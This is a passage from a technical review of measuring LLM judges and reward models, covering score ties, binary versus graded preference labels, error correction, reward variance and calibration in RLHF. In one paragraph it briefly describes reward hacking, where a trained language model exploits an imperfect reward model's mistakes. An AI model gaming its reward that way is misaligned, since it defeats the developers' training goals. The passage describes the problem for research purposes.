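For preferences, a tie option only partly solves the problem, because an annotator may choose it when two responses are equally good or when the better one depends on whether the user wants detail or brevity. "Slightly better" is ambiguous in the same way. Separate options for "equally good" and "depends on the user" would distinguish the two cases.

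### Whole-number scores hide small differences

Graders can also lose information about preference strength when they give whole-number scores, because these often tie. Girrbach and colleagues measured this in September 2025 with 12 judges and 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, it scored the preferred response higher in 61.2% and tied the two in 27.1%.

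The researchers then used the judge's probability-weighted average score instead. The table compares the two scoring methods on ten collections of response pairs and on a separate group of benchmarks with ratings of single responses. When calculating accuracy, the researchers broke ties at random.

| Judge | Accuracy, whole numbers | Accuracy, weighted average | Pearson, whole numbers | Pearson, weighted average |
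|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

For the first three judges, accuracy rose by four to six points, while the correlation hardly changed. This makes sense because a small fraction of a point can break a tie but barely affects a correlation. The gains were only two to three points on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences, while some of the other collections use GPT-4's. The weighted average also made Qwen3 14B much worse, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to poorly calibrated probabilities. Developers should therefore test the method on each judge before relying on it.

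Giving a judge more possible scores doesn't necessarily help if it uses only a few of them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that could score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values and tied 67% of pairs. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely scores rose slightly, from 17% to 20% of pairs. Ties between its average scores, rounded to whole numbers, fell from 16% to 3%.

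Asking a judge to explain its reasoning first can also hide small differences, because the judge often becomes nearly certain of one score. With average scores, Llama-3.1-8B was 72.7% accurate on RewardBench when it explained its reasoning and 79.3% when it didn't. For GPT-4o, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### The case for asking only which response is better

Binary choices are simple to explain and don't depend on how each person uses a scale. Fine scales can produce very inconsistent answers. In PRISM, a data set of conversations with LLMs, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person scored the same response from the same model twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. They searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how common such inconsistency is.

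Binary choices should also be quicker, but the time saved may be as small as it was for Whitfill and Slocum's annotators, probably because most of the work is reading the responses.

A further advantage is that a judge's errors are easier to correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing. Applied to preferences, let p be the share of pairs in which the judge prefers a new system. Let q_1 be the chance that the judge agrees when people prefer the new system, and q_0 the chance that it agrees when they prefer the old one. The corrected share is:

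(p + q_0 - 1) / (q_0 + q_1 - 1)

If the judge prefers the new system in 60% of pairs, and q_1 is 0.9 and q_0 is 0.7, the corrected share is 50%, so the new system's apparent advantage comes entirely from the judge's errors. The method also extends to more than two labels, but a seven-grade scale requires estimating 42 error rates instead of two.

The correction assumes that disagreements between people have already been resolved. It can also fail if the researcher estimates the error rates on filtered pairs. Suppose half of the pairs are clear and half are close, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones. If people prefer the new system in 70% of each group, the judge picks it in 60% of all pairs. The formula recovers the 70% if the researcher uses the overall agreement rate of 75%, but gives 62.5% if the researcher uses the 90% rate from the clear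 pairs.

These are good reasons to analyse binary labels, but weaker reasons to collect only binary labels. A researcher can turn grades into binary choices later but can't recover preference strength from a binary choice. It is therefore safer to collect grades with a tie option and publish every annotator's answer, so that other researchers can reduce the grades differently. Binary labels are enough when a developer only needs to know which response people prefer, or when annotators can't use a graded scale consistently.

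## Which measure predicts how well a grader works in use

Researchers can test which agreement measure matters in practice by using several graders for the same job, measuring the results, and checking which measure would have predicted them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the first direct test of this kind on language model training. They called their benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a reward model's scores guide the training.

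### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. Each copy learned from its reward model's pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the chosen answer and less likely to write the rejected one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine copies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

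The best copy finished 44 points above the worst, so it would win about 56% of contests between the two. Four of the nine copies finished slightly below the model they started from.

The researchers had also measured how well each reward model agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes. Pairwise accuracy best predicted how well the trained copies did. Spearman and Kendall correlations between the reward model's ranking of 20 chat models and the human ranking were almost useless as predictors. Measures based on win rates and confidence fell in between. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy did best because every pair is scored separately, while a ranking averages many pairs.

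The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the human results. It rose to 0.80 when they scored each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weakness in the reward model. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a rough 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, and a correlation of zero has one from -0.66 to 0.66. The researchers also tried dozens of combinations of measure and category, so the best of them probably looks better than it is. LMArena's finding in favour of accuracy, mentioned earlier, comes from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

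The experiment provides little evidence about preference strength. The human labels recorded only a winner, and accuracy left out ties, so the researchers couldn't test any measure of graded strength. Training also ignored the size of the reward models' score differences. DPO received a chosen and a rejected answer, and any reward model that ranked the 16 answers in the same order would have produced the same pairs. Accuracy had an advantage in this test because only order could affect the result.

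The choice of pairs may matter as much as the formula. Accuracy on RewardBench was negatively correlated with the human results, although it is the same kind of measure. This may be partly because Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in those scores.

### Picking the best of several answers

The evidence that accuracy predicts how well a grader works in use is strongest when a developer uses the grader to pick one answer from several. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on this task. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing benchmarks, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2, which are mostly accuracies, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The models varied widely in ability, which makes a high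 correlation easier to get.

A reward model that orders every pair correctly always makes the best choice. For imperfect graders, accuracy can be misleading, as the earlier example of 1,000 answers showed. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Eddie Landesberg measures the cost of a grader's mistakes with a quantity he calls recovery:

recovery = (quality of the grader's picks - quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers - quality of random picks)

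Recovery is 100% for a perfect grader and 0% for one that does no better than chance. One of his examples has four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The table adds two imaginary graders, one that only swaps the top two answers and one that puts the best answer first but reverses the order of the other three.

| Measure | Swaps the top two | Reverses the other three |
|---|---|---|
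| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 50% |
| Strength-weighted accuracy | 70% | 94% |
| Recovery | -27% | 100% |

The grader with 83% accuracy does worse than chance here, because a random pick has an average quality of 0.74 and this grader always selects the answer with a quality of 0.70. Weighting each pair by its difference in quality ranks the two graders correctly. The strength of human preferences therefore matters for selection in principle, since it determines how much quality is lost by a wrong choice. But neither study tested whether strength-weighted accuracy predicts recovery better than plain accuracy on real data.

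The size of the differences between a grader's scores can affect correlation with little effect on recovery. Landesberg fitted a curve to bring five judges' scores closer to the reference scores without changing their order. The judges' correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by only 0.3 percentage points, as expected when selection uses only the order of the scores.

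Landesberg mainly criticizes the correlation between a judge's scores and reference scores across all prompts. In his test on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.47 but a recovery of only 21%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random guess. The correlation within prompts was only 0.27, so pooling had inflated the result, as described in the first section. He then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

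| Judge | Correlation, all prompts together | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranks all five judges correctly, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. These results are therefore stronger evidence against treating a pooled correlation as a measure of usefulness than against using it to compare judges on the same data. Comparing pooled correlations across data sets is much riskier. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, GPT-5's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart.

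A developer usually has to choose among answers from a single model, which tend to be more alike than answers from different models. In a small pilot using single-model answers to 24 prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%. The reference scores in that pilot came from another LLM.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, mainly because it removed most ties. But when Landesberg compared methods for choosing among four answers on a fixed budget, scoring each answer separately did better than comparing every pair. So a grading method that does better on pairs may not have the same advantage when choosing among more answers.

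### Why an accurate grader can teach slowly

Unlike selection, training can depend on the size of score differences. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The further an answer's score is from the average, the larger the change.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues use this to prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can be a poor teacher. They define reward variance as the average squared distance between an answer's score and the average score, over the answers the model is likely to write. This is half the average squared score difference between two such answers. Their argument has five steps:

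1. If the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the model is likely to write, reward variance is low.
2. The training signal, called the gradient, is then close to zero.
3. The gradient also can't grow quickly later, because the higher-order derivatives that would make it grow are close to zero too.
4. The minimum time needed to improve by a given amount therefore rises as variance falls, in proportion to variance^(-1/3). If variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer.
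5. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a variance as low as we like.

Conversely, in a simplified model of training, a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly can still lead to fast learning if it scores one excellent answer much higher than the rest.

Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so researchers can compare the variances of reward models only after putting their scores on a common scale. Rescaling doesn't completely solve the problem, because a reward model might have large score differences between answers the language model almost never writes and only small differences between the answers it does write.

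Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used scores from ArmoRM, a reward model, as the "true" scores in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on data containing different shares of Pythia's own answers, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
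|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| None | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The reward model that ranked answers in the true order, but with smaller gaps between their scores, improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true score after one pass through the training data. Accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at -0.28 with that improvement, and an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

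The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the artificial reward model. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the five ordinary reward models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two made some of them more effective for training. The results from the artificial model are good evidence that low variance slows training, but they don't show how often real reward models have this problem.

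High variance isn't enough either. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true scores didn't rise to match. Training for longer with an imperfect reward model can even lower the true score, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This problem, called reward hacking, is one reason accuracy still matters.

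Reward variance uses the size of a grader's score differences, but it doesn't compare them with the strength of human preferences. In the six-pair example, P and Q have the same average squared score difference, 4.7, although Q's largest differences are on the pairs where people's preferences were weakest. The experiment shows that a reward model has to separate answers clearly, but not that its score differences must match the strength of human preferences. In the first few passes through the data, training on some of the imperfect reward models improved Pythia's true scores faster than training on the true scores themselves.

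### A good teacher for one model only

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, by reinforcement learning. Its average score on nine benchmarks was 54.1 before this training. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but beyond a certain point, higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 brought little further benefit. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO.

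Training went much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could score near the top of RewardBench 2 and still fail to improve Tulu, even though both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts. The same pattern appeared with other accuracy benchmarks. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary for training but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the method behind a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

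Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best of four public reward models changed with the language model they were training. In their theory, this happens because a reward model may separate one language model's typical answers clearly but barely separate another's. No scoring method can reveal this from a fixed set of response pairs, so developers should include answers from the model they plan to train in the test set. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports a similar dependence on the language model when reward models that score individual reasoning steps are used for selection.

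### Scoring the gaps between equally good answers

RewardBench 2 does test the size of score differences in one of its six categories, called Ties. Its 102 prompts have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues combine two conditions:

- **Accuracy:** Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one.
- **Margin:** The gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

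Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 3.5. It meets the accuracy condition but fails the other, because the gap between the two correct answers (1) is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown" (0.5). If "brown" scored 2.5, the model would meet both conditions. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes neither result, so the test compares relative gaps without assuming a scale.

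The margin condition is meant to stop training from teaching a model to say "red" every time. That aim is sensible, but scores on Ties correlated less with success at selecting answers than scores on most other categories did. Malik and colleagues point out that their selection tasks don't involve the ability Ties measures, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that the margin condition is useless. They didn't test separately whether the condition predicts training results, and the Ties labels record only whether an answer is correct, not how strongly people prefer it.

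### Counting only the harmful mistakes

In April 2026, several of the same researchers returned to the question of which mistakes matter in training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some wrong scores do no harm and a few even help:

- **Harmful errors:** A bad answer gets the highest score, so the language model learns to write it. A bad answer with a middling score can also slow training down.
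- **Benign errors:** An answer gets the wrong score, but the score is below average, so training makes the answer less likely anyway. Errors on answers the language model almost never writes also have little effect.
- **Beneficial errors:** A mediocre answer gets a low score, which stops the language model from settling for it.

They turned this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. Let V be the average score that the reward model gives to the language model's own answers to a prompt. The reward model gets an example right if:

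highest score of a rejected answer < the larger of V and the preferred answer's score

Suppose V is 5. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one 4, plain accuracy counts this as a mistake but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would discourage both answers. If the answers score 6 and 7 instead, both measures count a mistake, because training would favour the worse answer.

A reward model can get 100% on this measure by scoring every answer in the test set below V, even if it puts every pair in the wrong order. Scores this low could easily occur if the test answers are much weaker than the language model's, so researchers should report plain accuracy as well.

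Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM for the true scores. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than plain accuracy with the improvement in true score. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also lost less of the possible improvement than choosing the one with the highest plain accuracy. Weighting the examples by how likely the language model was to write the answers didn't consistently help.

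Even so, none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a rough 95% interval from -0.2 to 0.8. Testing the reward models on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts made the predictions noticeably worse. Shang and colleagues suggest that there may be a limit to how well measures based on rankings can predict, because a ranking contains only coarse information about the true scores. This is a reason to collect preference strength, but they didn't test a measure that uses it.

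Their theory also gives a reason to be cautious about copying human preference strengths exactly. In one simulation, the best answer has a true score of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others -1. If the language model is initially much more likely to write the mediocre answer, training on the true scores leaves it favouring that answer for a long time. Changing the mediocre answer's score to -1 makes the model move directly to the best one. In this case, a reward model that reproduced the true strengths perfectly would train the language model more slowly than one that made this mistake.

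The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified model, but an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect. The prompts included two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half credit for each constraint met, and the other gave credit only if the response met both. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, the half-credit version could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing version could teach both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both versions tended to work well.

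### Does confidence matter in training?

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two graders for software engineering tasks, in which a language model tries to fix a fault in a program. Using the graders to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But in reinforcement learning, the model improved steadily with one grader, while training collapsed with the other.

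The grader that worked was about three times better calibrated, and its probability of scoring a successful attempt above a failed one was 0.095 higher. That probability is a form of pairwise accuracy, calculated across all tasks together, so we can't tell whether poor calibration or poor ordering caused training to collapse.

In the larger comparison, a language model trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 12.0% of the programming problems in SWE-Bench Live, compared with 20.4% when trained with a well-calibrated one. The poorly calibrated reward model was again worse at separating successes from failures, so the same uncertainty applies. Both experiments show that a reward model's skill at picking the best attempt doesn't guarantee good results in training. Neither measures preference strength, because the labels record only whether an attempt passed the tests.

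A grader also has to stay reliable as the language model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a test of two rewards on 25,600 answers that a language model wrote during each training run. One reward had a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other, and separated right from wrong answers slightly better. Its advantage only partly carried over to the trained model. For some groups of answers, both rewards gave almost no usable signal, which is the problem of low reward variance.

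Developers may have to choose between accuracy and calibration. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), ordinary reward models trained on a single winner for each pair tended to be somewhat more accurate but worse calibrated than those trained on the annotators' split. Models trained on the split gave smaller score differences, which preserved some of the disagreement between annotators. Their scores therefore match consensus better, but the smaller differences could also weaken the training signal.

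In training, then, the size of a reward model's score differences clearly matters, but we still don't know whether it helps if they match the strength of human preferences. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would compare two reward models with the same accuracy and variance, one making its mistakes on slight preferences, like P, and the other on strong ones, like Q.

### Comparing whole systems

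A measure that predicts training results badly may still be the right one for ranking systems. Frick and colleagues used a set of votes to test reward models, and the same votes can be used to compare accuracy and ranking. The table shows four graders. The LLM judges used instructions from either Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval. The win-rate correlation compares the grader's win rates between systems with the human win rates.

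| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | Win-rate correlation | Kendall's tau, ranking of 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Arena-Hard | 65.7% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the AlpacaEval instructions differ by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, but Gemini orders about 95% of the pairs of systems as humans do and Claude only about 86%. Athene-RM-70B, the reward model that produced the best copy in the training experiment, is more accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro but ranks the systems less well. A developer who wants to use a grader to rank systems should therefore test how well it ranks them.

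Preference strength has a more clearly demonstrated benefit here than in the other two uses. The estimates by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, described earlier, imply that using the size of each difference reduces the number of prompts needed to detect a small lead by nearly a fifth. The sizes came from the LLM judge, so this shows that a judge's stated strengths help identify which system is ahead, but not that they match the strengths people would report.
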